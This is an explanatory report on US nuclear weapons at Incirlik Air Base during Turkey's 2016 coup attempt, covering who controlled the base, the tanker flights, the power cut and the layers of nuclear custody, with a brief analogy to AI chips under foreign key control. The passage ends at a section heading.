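# US nuclear weapons at Incirlik during Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, and what the case implies for AI data centres under foreign control

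## The base, the bombs and who controlled what

Incirlik Air Base is about ten kilometres east of the centre of Adana in southern Turkey, and about thirty kilometres inland from the Mediterranean. Turkey owns the base and the Turkish Air Force runs it, with an American air wing as a tenant. By unofficial accounts, the United States has kept nuclear bombs there for decades. In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, and some of the plotters used Incirlik. The Turkish authorities then cut the base's electricity, closed its airspace, restricted entry and arrested its Turkish commander, while American forces kept custody of the bombs.

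Analysts have drawn different conclusions from those days. Some see them as evidence that American custody of the bombs worked, others see them as a reason to remove the bombs from Turkey, and others emphasise how much of the base Turkey was able to shut down. Each interpretation depends on who controlled which part of Incirlik, which is less obvious than the phrase "American nuclear base" suggests.

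### A Turkish base with an American tenant

The US Army Corps of Engineers began building Incirlik in 1951, and in December 1954 the Turkish General Staff and the US Air Force signed an agreement to use it jointly. *39th ABW leadership greets new 10th Tanker Base commander* (Sikorski, 2014), a news item from the American wing's press office, describes the base as a Turkish Air Force installation. The 10th Tanker Base Command, the Turkish unit whose refuelling aircraft fly from there, runs it, and the American 39th Air Base Wing is its partner in operations and exercises. The item covers the arrival of a new Turkish commander, Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van, whom an American colonel and his staff greeted in October 2014. Turkish authorities arrested Van twenty-one months later.

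The legal basis for the American presence is the Agreement for Cooperation on Defense and Economy, which the two governments signed in Ankara on 29 March 1980 under Articles II and III of the North Atlantic Treaty. The US Congress had imposed an arms embargo after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and in 1975 Turkey responded by announcing that it would close the American bases and hand them to the Turkish Air Force. Incirlik and İzmir stayed open, but only for NATO purposes. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978 and normal operations resumed.

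In March 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Turkish foreign minister, Vahit Halefoğlu, exchanged letters extending the 1980 agreement to 18 December 1990. It would then continue from year to year until both governments agreed to end it or one of them gave three months' notice before a yearly term ran out (*Agreement Between the United States and Turkey Supplementing and Extending the Agreement*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1987). The American side also undertook to ask Congress every year for substantial aid to Turkey. Turkey registered the letters with the United Nations in February 2012, which suggests that it still considered the agreement in force four years before the coup attempt.

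The United States needed Turkey's separate approval to bomb the Islamic State in Syria from Incirlik, because its right to be at the base did not include a general right to fly from it. Turkey agreed in July 2015. A Turkish foreign ministry spokesman said at the time that the deal covered only the fight against the Islamic State and not air support for Kurdish fighters allied with the Americans.

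### Nuclear sharing, the bomb, the vault and the lock

Nuclear sharing is the NATO arrangement under which some allies host American nuclear bombs and some provide aircraft to deliver them in a war. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf 2016) notes that every ally except France takes part in NATO's nuclear planning, but only some store weapons. The US Congressional Research Service issued this briefing eighteen days after the coup attempt.

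The fullest public account of where the weapons are is the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* now written by staff of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation. Its recent survey, *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), lists six long-standing storage bases in five countries: two in Italy and one each in Turkey, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. The other five bases have aircraft on hand that can carry the bombs, but Turkey does not let the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik. In a crisis, American aircraft would have to fly in and collect the weapons, or a transport aircraft would have to take them somewhere else first.

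The B61 is an air-dropped nuclear bomb about twelve feet long. Woolf points out that it is hard to move without the proper equipment. The United States has only recently finished deploying the version now in Europe, the guided B61-12, so the weapons at Incirlik in 2016 were older models.

The bombs are stored in underground vaults in the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs and has an elevator drive that raises them to floor level. The US Air Force installed vaults in 33 shelters at Incirlik in the late 1990s. In 2015 a new security perimeter went up around 21 of these shelters. Kristensen and colleagues infer from this that those 21 are the ones in use, which would give room for 84 bombs. *Upgrades At US Nuclear Bases In Europe Acknowledge Security Risk* (Kristensen, 2015) tracks the construction on commercial satellite images. Woolf lists the reported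 additions as double fencing, lighting, cameras and intrusion detectors.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without an authorisation code. Woolf writes that the Incirlik bombs "reportedly" have one, and that word justifiably appears often in public writing on these weapons.

### The division of control

The base had an outer perimeter, made up of the fence and gates around the whole installation, and a newer double fence around the shelters with the vaults. Custody, meaning physical possession and guarding of the weapons, began at the inner fence. The table shows who controlled each part of the base in July 2016 and how firm the evidence is.

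| What | Who controlled it | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Turkey | Sikorski: a Turkish Air Force installation |
| Outer perimeter | Turkey | Inference from Turkish command of the base; Turkish authorities restricted entry in July 2016 |
| Inner perimeter | United States | Woolf: US forces were responsible for security there |
| Airspace | Turkey | Turkish authorities closed it in July 2016 |
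| Electricity from outside | Turkey | Woolf: the government cut power for nearly a week |
| Local labour | Turkey, as far as getting to work was concerned | Inference from Turkish control of the gates |
| Bombs | United States | Woolf: US forces guarded the shelters |
| PAL codes | United States | Inference from American custody; Woolf reports the lock but does not discuss who keeps the codes |

Turkey, the host state, controlled nearly everything that US forces at Incirlik needed to operate: the land, the gates, the airspace and the electricity supply. The United States controlled the few things that anyone would need to detonate a bomb. A power to deny is the ability to stop an asset from working, and a power to use is the ability to make it work for oneself. Turkey had considerable power to deny at Incirlik but, on the evidence in the table, no power to use.

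The table simplifies by treating Turkey as a single party, when for some hours in July 2016 it was divided. According to the government, which cut the power to the base, the officer in charge of the outer perimeter was on the side of the coup.

### How many bombs

The US government neither confirms nor denies that it keeps nuclear weapons at any particular place, and NATO is no more open. *Warning Bells Around Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, Lunn's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative from about the time of the coup attempt, notes that the alliance had still not identified the host countries. But a leaked American cable from November 2009, discussed by Lewis (2010) in *NATO Nukes*, indicates that Turkey was one of them. According to the cable, Philip Gordon, a US assistant secretary of state, warned a German official that withdrawing the bombs from Germany, and perhaps from Belgium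 and the Netherlands, could make it politically very difficult for Turkey "to maintain its own stockpile".

Every public figure for the number of bombs at Incirlik is an outside estimate. The usual one for 2016 is about 50, which Woolf attributes to "unofficial reports". Hans Kristensen, who directs the Federation of American Scientists' work on nuclear arsenals, explained its origin in *Urgent*, the federation's appeal to take the weapons out of Turkey. He estimated that Incirlik held 90 bombs in 2000, 40 of them meant for Turkish F-16 fighters. Those 40 had been kept at two Turkish bases, Akıncı and Balıkesir, 20 at each, until 1996, when the US Air Force withdrew the units that looked after them and moved the bombs to Incirlik. They went back to the United States around 2005, leaving 50. Kristensen put the total number of American nuclear bombs in Europe at 150, which would make Incirlik's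 share a third. Woolf put it at around 200, which would make the share a quarter.

Later estimates are lower. *United States nuclear weapons, 2021*, an earlier edition of the Notebook, puts the stock at about 20 and says the numbers "appear to have been reduced" from up to 50. Its evidence that any bombs remained was indirect. Rumours spread in late 2017 that the weapons had been quietly removed, but in 2019 the press reported that American officials had been reviewing plans for an emergency evacuation of the weapons, which would have been pointless if the vaults were empty. In December 2025, Kristensen and colleagues put the figure at 20 to 30. They also cite a visit to Incirlik in July 2023 by senior officers from the US Air Force's nuclear office in Europe, who came to discuss the "surety mission", the Air Force's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. Incirlik is still tied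 with Aviano in Italy for the largest estimated stock, since the other long-standing bases have an estimated 10 to 15 bombs each.

It is unclear why the figure fell. The 2025 column calls the present stock a significant drop from the 90 bombs of 2000, but its passage on Incirlik does not explain the later fall from about 50. The Air Force may have flown bombs out after the coup attempt or before it, or analysts may have revised a number that had been too high all along. The word "appear" in the 2021 edition is consistent with all three explanations, so the lower estimate does not prove that the coup attempt led Washington to move any bombs.

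The estimates have a limited track record. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the European total at about 100 bombs in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. They combine government documents, press and think-tank reports and satellite images, and check their findings privately with officials where they can. They claim relatively high confidence in their American figures. When the US government disclosed that its whole stockpile stood at 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, their own estimate had been 3,708. That is very close, but it tests only the national total. No government has ever released a count for an individual base in Turkey, and an error of 20 bombs, which would barely affect the national figure, would be most of the estimated total at Incirlik today.

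### Whose aircraft would have carried them

Sources also conflict on whether Turkey had aircraft that could deliver the bombs. Woolf wrote in August 2016 that Turkey did not maintain nuclear-capable aircraft, and treated this as one thing that set Incirlik apart. But according to second-hand accounts, the US Air Force told Congress in 2010 that Turkish F-16s had the nuclear role. Without the statement's wording, it is hard to know whether it meant that the aircraft were ready for the mission or only committed to it on paper.

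The Notebook's position lies between the two. Kristensen and colleagues write in the 2025 column that Turkish and Greek F-16s are dual-capable, meaning they can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, but now serve "only a contingency nuclear role". The vaults at the Turkish national bases are empty and in caretaker status. An earlier edition, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), is consistent with this. It counts seven NATO members that contribute dual-capable aircraft, which seems to include Turkey and Greece alongside the United States, Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

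In *Türkiye, NATO and Extended Deterrence*, Alkis examines the role of Turkish F-16s in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise. Their participation does not prove that they are rehearsing nuclear strikes, because allies with no nuclear role also send conventional fighters to support the exercise.

Most likely, Turkey had some F-16s able to carry a B61 but no standing duty to do so, in which case Woolf's flat denial went a little too far. This affects how one judges the danger in 2016. A rebel who got hold of a bomb would have lacked the code and, if no Turkish aircraft could carry the weapon, the means to deliver it as well. If some aircraft could carry it, security depended more on the guards, the vaults and the lock.

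### Foreign-keyed compute

Foreign-keyed compute means AI chips that are located in one country and run only while a party in another country, the key-holder, authorises them. Control at Incirlik was split in a similar way. Turkey controlled the ground, the gates and the power supply, while the United States held the code that anyone would need to use the bombs. The coup attempt in July 2016 strained this arrangement at a time when Turkey's own chain of command had broken. The comparison between bombs and chips is an analogy, and none of the writers on Incirlik cited above makes it.

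## What happened at the base in July 2016

According to prosecutors, the plotters planned to start at three in the morning on Saturday 16 July. On Friday someone tipped off the Turkish intelligence service, the general staff took precautions, and the plotters moved the start to that evening. *İddianamelerde 15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi ve FETÖ* (Uzun, Akgün and Yücel, 2017) compiles this account from the indictments. It was written for SETA, a think tank close to the government, and lists more than 8,000 soldiers, 35 planes and 37 helicopters on the plotters' side. The plotters' headquarters was Akıncı, an air base near Ankara that had once stored American nuclear bombs. Turkey blames the attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric then living in Pennsylvania. Gülen denied any part in it.

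Incirlik was valuable to the plotters because it had seven tanker aircraft. With these, their fighters could refuel over Ankara and would not have to land at a base that the other side might have taken.

### The tanker flights

Most of the public detail about the Turkish side of the base comes from the criminal case over events at Akıncı. In *A sleepy general on the night of the coup* (Hürriyet Daily News), columnist Sedat Ergin summarises the prosecutors' allegations against Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van, the Turkish commander of Incirlik. They alleged that crews learned at about noon on Friday that they would fly the mission that night or on Saturday, and that Van made sure personnel outside the plot left early. Yeni Şafak, a pro-government newspaper, adds that he ended the working day at 3 p.m., citing the heat. At 7:05 p.m. General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, forbade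 all military take-offs, but Van still called his team in for 9 p.m.

Sources disagree about when the tankers left. The Defence Ministry gave its radar record of the night to a parliamentary inquiry, and the pro-government Daily Sabah published parts of it in *Defense Ministry report reveals İncirlik Air Base links to putschist F-16 pilots* (2017). Radar first detected a tanker with the call sign Asena 02 at 9:50 p.m. and another, Asena 01, at 9:53. Uzun and colleagues place the tanker activity at about 9:43 and 9:47, which fits take-offs a few minutes before radar contact. But Ergin writes that two tankers left at around 10:45 p.m. and landed at around 6 a.m.

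The gap is close to an hour, so someone may have made a mistake converting or copying the times, though nothing confirms this. The earlier time is more credible because it comes from radar, though the prosecutors may have taken their figures from the same record. The difference affects how one judges Van. Soldiers closed the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul at about ten, and the news channels then began reporting it. A commander who launched tankers at 9:50 could say he knew of no coup, but that would be much harder to believe if he launched them at 10:45.

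A third tanker, Asena 03, flew that night. Its co-pilot, Lieutenant Fatih Akbulut, testified that Van told the crew to head north towards Ankara, refuel any aircraft on request and stay off the radio. Akbulut said this made him suspicious, because the tankers normally flew east and southeast to support operations against Kurdish militants. According to Yeni Şafak, Van had ordered all seven tankers made ready, but the other four never took off. The air operations centre at Eskişehir, which controls Turkish military airspace, warned the crews by radio to return to base or face attack. Van told them to ignore the warnings.

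The ministry's evidence that the tankers refuelled the plotters' jets was indirect. Its radar record showed Asena 01 flying close to a group of suspected F-16s from 3:10 to 3:27, from 4:00 to 4:17 and from 4:48 to 5:05, and Asena 03 beside F-16s between 5:24 and 5:33. Daily Sabah reported that the ministry conceded there was "no definite evidence of refueling activity" and inferred the refuelling from the time the aircraft spent together.

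Testimony from the crews is stronger evidence on this point. Akbulut said he felt responsible for fuelling a jet that dropped bombs and killed people, although he denied joining the coup. Another tanker pilot, Hızır Özyuva, confirmed that Van had ordered him to refuel the jets, according to Timeturk's *Turkey* (2020), a report on the verdicts. Both men had good reason to say they were following orders, but much less reason to invent the refuelling.

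The indictment alleges ten refuellings and links them to the bombing of the presidential complex, parliament and the police special operations headquarters. Parts of this account are hard to match with the published radar times. The plotters bombed the police headquarters at 12:03 a.m., three hours before Asena 01's first recorded approach to the F-16s. Asena 02 may have refuelled jets earlier; Daily Sabah gives no times for its meetings with them. The radar times fit better with the second attack on parliament, at about 3:24, and the bombs near the presidential complex, at about 6:19.

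According to Ergin, Van also sent up two F-16s from Incirlik at 1:10 a.m., on an order from the plotters at Akıncı. Ergin does not say in his column what the jets did next.

### Loyal fighters on the same runway

Some Turkish pilots at Incirlik were not with the plotters. By about five in the morning, the operations centre at Eskişehir was ordering fighters to take off and stop the jets flying from Akıncı, and it asked the 152nd Squadron, on temporary duty at Incirlik, to join in. In Hürriyet Daily News' *The talk with US officer on the morning of the coup attempt*, Ergin recounts the testimony of one of the squadron's officers, Lieutenant Colonel Halil İbrahim Özdemir. Özdemir testified that he was waiting while the aircraft got ready when Van appeared, took him into his vehicle and drove to the jets. Van got out and asked the lead pilot where he was going and whether he meant to shoot his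 friends.

Özdemir also described a uniformed American officer with them. He had never seen the man before and presumed he was Colonel John Walker, the senior American at the base. This identification is weak, which matters because Turkish politicians and newspapers later accused the Americans of complicity.

It is unclear whether the loyal jets took off. Ergin describes them as taking off to suppress the coup, but the testimony he quotes ends with Van questioning the pilot. Yeni Şafak reports that they did not fly because Van, who was in the control tower, heard the order from Eskişehir and never passed it on. The newspaper names a different squadron, the 154th, and may be describing an earlier moment, since pilots who had received no order are unlikely to have been preparing their aircraft at five. In both accounts, Van tried to keep loyal fighters on the ground.

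Civilian officials had no more success with Van than Eskişehir did. Ergin writes that the governor of Adana telephoned Van but could not reach him. Yeni Şafak reports that the governor, the chief prosecutor and local army and gendarmerie commanders got through but failed to persuade him. Van told the court that he had recognised the governor's voice, but that the governor could not hear him.

### Van's visit to the Americans

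Van went to see the Americans at around eight on Saturday morning. His driver and bodyguard, Sergeant Emrah Kuzu, testified that he waited outside an American building while Van was inside. Colonel Erhan Gazioğlu, the base's operations commander, who had co-piloted Asena 02 that night, rang to ask where they were and then went in as well. The two officers came out after about fifteen minutes. Van returned to his headquarters, went into his office, then came out and told Kuzu to lock it. Soldiers and police arrested Van there a little later.

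American newspapers reported within days that Van had asked for asylum. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) draws on interviews that people at the base gave to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. In this account, Van crossed the tarmac to beg the Americans for political asylum, and they told him they could do nothing for him because Incirlik was Turkish soil. Van himself said that he had a meeting with Walker about problems in the coalition's operations.

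Accounts of Van's arrest differ on the place and the day. Timeturk reports that the authorities seized him in Walker's office, where he had gone hoping to flee to Germany. Kuzu testified that the arrest took place at Van's own headquarters. Kuzu's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and Kuzu was with Van, though he too was close to the plot. Kuzu's father belonged to the team that went to Marmaris to seize President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Stars and Stripes' *Incirlik relying on generators to power operations* (2016) reports that Turkish authorities took Van and numerous soldiers into custody on Sunday. A news agency photograph shows him on his way to an Adana courthouse that day. Police most likely detained him on Saturday morning and brought him before a judge on Sunday. Armenpress' *Turkish commander of air base housing US nukes detained* relays a report from the news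 agency AFP that more than a dozen lower-ranking officers were detained with him.

Van gave different explanations for the tanker flights. When the crews landed, he assembled them in the briefing room and told them to testify that he had described the mission as a counter-terrorism operation. He told prosecutors that an order had come by military telephone from the air force operations centre in Ankara, but that he could not remember who gave it "because I was sleepy". Yeni Şafak quotes a different defence, that the tankers went up to refuel the F-16s that were going to stop the coup. If that was their purpose, Van had no obvious reason to tell the crews to ignore Eskişehir, which was directing those F-16s.

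The plotters' list named him as martial law commander of Adana. *Yeni Şafak* also claims that on the day before the coup he met 25 people, most of them businessmen, showed some of them hangars and arsenals, and joked about making them mayors. The newspaper cites only unnamed sources for this and does not indicate that the group went near the American vaults.

In late November 2020 a court in Ankara gave Van 79 aggravated life sentences, the most severe penalty in Turkish law, and another 3,901 years and six months in prison. Timeturk lists the main charges as attempting to overthrow the constitutional order, attempting to assassinate the president and killing 77 people.

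### When the power went off

Turkish authorities cut the base's outside electricity at roughly 7:30 on Saturday morning, according to Stars and Stripes, the newspaper of the US armed forces. Van visited the Americans about half an hour later.

The interviews that Sisk relays seem to put the power cut earlier. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group at the base, recalled that a subordinate told him to turn on the television because a coup was under way. Some of his aircraft were still in the air over Turkey, Iraq and Syria. While he was wondering what to do if someone attacked the base, the power went out, including in the control tower. Sisk places this just after a Turkish tanker had taken off. Read literally, this account would mean that the power failed on Friday night, while Van was still running the base for the plotters.

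But other reports support the account that power was cut on Saturday morning. Sisk's *Turkey Cuts Power to Incirlik Air Base, Suspends Military Flights* (2016) reports that on Friday night in Washington, already early Saturday in Turkey, US defence officials described Incirlik as unaffected and still operating flights. Middle East Eye's live blog entry *Incirlike airbase shut down and power cut off* also reports that the US secretary of state, John Kerry, had described the base as functioning earlier on Saturday morning. The interviews probably describe events several hours apart as a single scene. A brief power failure on Friday followed by the deliberate cut on Saturday would also reconcile the accounts, although none of them mentions two outages.

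Emergency generators soon got the control tower working again. Sergeants went door to door waking people, and by daybreak the base was on full alert, with personnel sheltering in place.

Commercial power returned on Friday 22 July. The U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*, a European Command news release, dates the outage from 16 July. Air Force publications give different lengths for it. Incirlik Air Base's *39th LRS fuels mission* reports that power returned six days after the cut. Brink (2016), in *Incirlik Commissary supports base during commercial power outage in Turkey*, reports that the base's grocery shop ran on generators for seven days. Rumbaugh (2016), in *39th CS keeps comm channels open*, describes an "eight day commercial power outage".

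Six days and seven days are the same period, counted as elapsed days or as calendar days including both ends. Eight days is right only if the count starts on Friday 15 July. That figure might reflect a failure on the first night, as Trucksa's account suggests, or just the habit of dating everything from the start of the coup. European Command's dates are safer to use.

### Who ordered the cut, and why

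The press and the US military attributed the cut to "Turkish authorities" or to the government, without naming a person or an office. On Monday 18 July the Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, left it to Turkish officials to explain the cause of the outage. The Turkish Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond to a question from Stars and Stripes. The evidence here does not establish who gave the order. The most likely places to find a name are the parliamentary inquiry's report and the full Akıncı judgment.

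A better answer about the motive comes from Erdoğan, who told CNN that week that the authorities shut off power at military bases around the country to make it harder for conspirators to use them. His explanation appears in an NBC News article of 20 July, *Incirlik Air Base* (Bruton, Williams and Kube, 2016), as it survives in NBC News Clone's *Incirlik Air Base*, a simplified copy on another site. The article also reported that the power had gone out within hours of the attempted takeover. The CNN interview was probably the one in *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, Erdoğan's first after the coup attempt, in which he spoke through a translator. The explanation is therefore a paraphrase of a translation, and Erdoğan had an interest in how the decision looked.

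That explanation is still plausible. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Turk slams cleric's U.S. domicile* also reported that all military bases in Turkey lost power on 16 July, in which case nobody had singled out the Americans. The timing fits too. Uzun and colleagues record that at about 7:31 that morning the prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, phoned a lieutenant general and ordered him to bomb the runway at Akıncı so that no more aircraft could take off without permission. If *Stars and Stripes* has the time right, Incirlik lost power within minutes of that call. Cutting the power to Incirlik, whose commander had been launching tankers for the plotters, would have served the same purpose without bombing the base.

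Erdoğan's explanation accounts for the start of the outage much better than its length. The electricity stayed off for six more days after Yıldırım announced, shortly before 1 p.m. on Saturday, that the coup had failed. Van was probably in custody by the time of that announcement.

One possible reason for the delay is that the authorities did not yet trust the base. Police were still making arrests there, the government was vetting the local workforce, and Yıldırım was still warning about plotters at large around the time the power returned. Another is that Ankara, which was demanding Gülen's extradition, was using the outage to put pressure on Washington. Stars and Stripes reported the delay alongside the extradition dispute but did not claim that one caused the other. Barack Obama raised the situation at Incirlik with Erdoğan by telephone on Tuesday 19 July, and on Wednesday Kerry expected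 the power back within a day or so. Neither fact shows that Turkey had asked for anything in return for restoring it.

The dates when other Turkish bases got their power back would help distinguish between these explanations. If most had electricity again by Sunday, a general security measure would not explain why Incirlik had to wait until Friday. Incirlik's role in the coup still could, because few other bases had a commander who spent the night working for it. None of the accounts cited here gives those dates, so the motive for the delay is less certain than the motive for the cut.

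### Airspace, gates and arrests

The airspace closure affected American operations more directly than the loss of electricity. On Saturday Turkey closed its airspace to military aircraft, and Cook confirmed that this had halted air operations at Incirlik. Daily Sabah attributes the closure to worry about the plotters' F-16s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Operations Resume at Incirlik, Diyarbakir* (2016) cites a Reuters report that two of these jets had locked their radars onto Erdoğan's plane as it flew to Istanbul.

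American missions against the Islamic State resumed on Sunday 17 July. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had been "intermittent" for several days before resuming properly, which suggests that they were only starting to recover on Sunday. The ban itself probably lasted about a day, with some disruption afterwards.

The US military moved missions to other bases in the region, and on Sunday the coalition still carried out 12 strikes in Syria and 11 in Iraq. Its spokesman, Colonel Christopher Garver, called the impact on the ground "exceedingly minimal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*. He said aircraft from elsewhere had flown further and refuelled more often in the air, as they had before Turkey opened Incirlik to the campaign. A military spokesman would want to reassure people, but the strike figures support him for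 that Sunday. They don't show how much the longer flights added to the campaign's cost.

Once the airspace had reopened, flights continued despite the power outage, with the base running on generators. After four days, Associated Press' *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power* reported that flights had suffered little, although commanders had moved some missions elsewhere. US defence officials nevertheless told CNN they were doing "prudent planning" in case they had to move operations out of Incirlik, a comment repeated in Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base*.

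Turkish authorities also closed the gates on Saturday. The US consulate in Adana warned Americans that local authorities were preventing movement on to and off the base, and told them to stay away until normal operations resumed. *Turkey authorities impose lockdown at İncirlik air base*, AFP's report of the message in Hürriyet Daily News, gives no reason for the lockdown.

It is harder to say when this ended. European Command said on Tuesday that supplies were still reaching the base, so the closure was not total by then. On Wednesday the roughly 2,700 American military personnel and civilians still could not leave, "for security reasons", according to NBC News Clone. Either the Turks or their own commanders could have been keeping them in, because the US military had been restricting travel in Turkey since the previous October. An American officer told NBC, in a later report that NBC News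 Clone also copied, that many local Turkish workers had not returned nearly a week after the coup attempt because the government was vetting them.

The arrests on the base began with Van and continued for several days. Master Sergeant Derrick Goode told the *Washington Post* that Turkish police occasionally drove on to the base to arrest someone. He said they never questioned American personnel or searched American facilities. Goode is only one witness and could not have watched every police car, but the accounts of the arrests cited here mention no Turkish search of the American area.

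### The blockade of 30 and 31 July

On the night of Saturday 30 July, eight days after the power came back, Turkish police and troops closed the base again by parking heavy vehicles across every entrance. Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs* (2016) cites the Turkish news agency İhlas, which reported that 7,000 troops and police took part and that the blockade lasted four hours. The agency said the authorities acted on intelligence that raised suspicions of a second coup. Civilians joined the crowd outside. The gates reopened early on Sunday after a meeting with security officials.

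The troop number and the motive both come secondhand from a single agency, and a figure as large and round as 7,000 calls for some caution. If the explanation is right, the operation targeted Turkish soldiers inside the base, although it also shut in the Americans. Truthdig's account mentions no power cut or airspace closure, and closing the gates for four hours at night would have had little effect on flying.

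General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was due in Turkey that Sunday. According to Sisk, the trip was mainly to get Turkish assurances that American operations from Incirlik could continue. After meeting Akar and Yıldırım, Dunford said the United States would have all the access it needed to the base.

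## The case that American custody held

None of the accounts of July 2016 cited here describes anyone trying to reach the nuclear weapons at Incirlik, even on the night Van ran the base for the plotters. People who think the alarm was overdone point to this and add that an attempt would have failed anyway, because the bombs' protection did not depend on a friendly base commander.

### Official assurances and the experts who agreed

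American officials first spoke about people and facilities. On 16 July, in *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*, the Pentagon's press secretary, Cook (2016), said that everyone appeared to be safe. The next day Cook said that base operations "have not been affected", although the base had just lost about a day's flying.

At a briefing on Monday 18 July, Cook took questions about the bombs. The Washington Examiner's *After Turkey coup, Pentagon says nukes are safe* reports that he said the Pentagon does not discuss its strategic assets but had taken "the prudent steps" needed to protect its people, facilities and weapons. *Dependents and Possibly Nukes Staying Put in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) reports that he also mentioned extra security for "special weapons" at the base. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, quotes the Air Force's budget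 request for 2015 as placing "special weapons" at storage sites in five countries, including Turkey. If Sisk has the wording right, Cook came close to confirming that there were nuclear weapons at Incirlik.

Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, was more direct a month later. Answering questions in New York on 17 August, she said "those nuclear weapons are safe and secure and we are very confident in that" (Ünal, 2016, *US air force secretary*). Ünal took her to mean the bombs at Incirlik. The next day, a news site claimed that the United States had begun moving them to Romania, which the Romanian defence minister denied.

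These assurances are weak evidence on their own. The Pentagon does not admit that the weapons are in Turkey, so it could hardly have announced a problem with them, and its spokesman might have said much the same after a close call. Statements from outside experts are more useful, especially from those who wanted the bombs removed and so had a reason to stress the danger.

Several experts thought the danger was small. For *In wake of Turkish coup attempt, concerns rise over tactical nukes*, Christenson (2016) spoke to Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had run US Strategic Command, and John Pike of the research site GlobalSecurity.org. Both questioned whether the bombs should be in Turkey but called the risk of losing them remote. Ronald Fogleman, a former Air Force chief of staff, thought it might be time to reassess the weapons' presence in Europe but said American involvement in storing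 them kept them secure. The Washington Examiner went further, reporting that non-proliferation experts agreed the weapons were in no danger of falling into the wrong hands. But the only expert it quotes, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, which campaigns for smaller arsenals, wanted the bombs brought home "before we lose one".

Kori Schake, a former official at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, defended American custody most forcefully, in a *New York Times* debate that week. *Coup Attempt Revives Debate on U.S. Nukes in Turkey* (Schneidmiller, 2016) quotes her argument that "ferociously well-trained and well-equipped American troops" would defend the weapons. If anyone threatened to seize them, she wrote, the United States would make keeping control its top priority and use all its military power to do so.

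The Congressional Research Service assessment of 2 August is more cautious but reaches a similar conclusion. Woolf writes that most experts thought US forces would probably stop most attempts to reach or damage the bombs. Some speculated that a determined group with inside help might get into the vaults and eventually overcome the locks. Others replied that the group would have to do this while American and NATO forces used every means, including deadly force, to get the weapon back. Woolf concludes that the group's chance of success is "extremely low". She bases this judgement on unclassified reports and expert opinion, and gives no numerical estimate.

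Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* quotes most of this passage, then a less reassuring comment by Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Fitzpatrick saw more reason to worry about the weapons than in any earlier Turkish coup, citing Van's part in the attempt and the Turkish labour minister's accusation that the United States was complicit. The two views are compatible, because a risk can rise a good deal and still be very low.

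### Fences, guards, vaults and locks as one system

Woolf's explanation of why the risk was low turns on delay. The protective features, she writes, are designed to slow down an intruder while security forces "defeat the threat and restore control". No fence or vault has to keep people out for ever. The condition for keeping custody is a simple inequality:

*D* > *R*

*D* is the time an intruder needs to get what he came for, and *R* is the time the owner needs to defeat him and restore control. Both are counted from the moment the guards detect the intruder. Neither number is public for Incirlik, but public descriptions show how each layer affects one or the other.

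Rofer (2016), a former Los Alamos official, gives the fullest description in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*. She had no special knowledge of Incirlik and assumed that it resembled other American storage sites. She describes the outer fence, probably with Turkish guards, as a poor barrier that mainly gives early warning to the people further inside. In July 2016 the Turkish troops at the base answered to Van, so the Americans could not have counted on that warning.

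The double fence around the weapons has cleared ground and sensors between its two lines. It slows an intruder somewhat, but it is more useful for detecting one early, because a vault that takes an hour to open gives no protection if nobody notices the intruder until the hour is over.

The guards lengthen *D* because an intruder has to fight his way forward, and if they defeat him on the spot, *R* is only as long as the fight. Hans Kristensen estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) that about 130 people in the security squadron at Incirlik were there solely to defend the weapons. Other American personnel could have joined them. Rofer expected their rules of engagement to include shooting to kill.

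Nieves Camacho (2016) reports in *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* that the guard squadron manned every section around the clock during the power cut and added security measures. Its members recovered from the heat in a few buildings with generator power, sometimes 40 or 50 to a building. The article comes from the American wing's press office and does not mention nuclear weapons. It is decent evidence that the guards stayed at their posts, but it does not show how they would have performed in a fight.

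The vault delays intruders while the guards know exactly where to find them. Rofer supposed that raising the bombs requires keys or codes, and that handling each bomb without a dolly would take two or three men.

Unlike the other layers, the permissive action link delays the detonation of a stolen bomb, not its theft. Someone who drives off with a locked B61 has already broken American custody, and the lock only stops him from using it. Rofer guessed that defeating the lock would take weeks or months, if it were possible at all, and American forces would be pursuing the thieves throughout. *D* is therefore much larger for an intruder who wants to use a bomb than for one who only wants to take it.

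Each of these layers provides little protection without the others. A vault only delays attackers, so guards must stop them before they reach the weapon. Without that delay, the guards would have to defeat the attackers immediately. The Department of Defense therefore treats safety, security and control together from the earliest stage of a weapon's design.

### Why the United States put locks on its bombs

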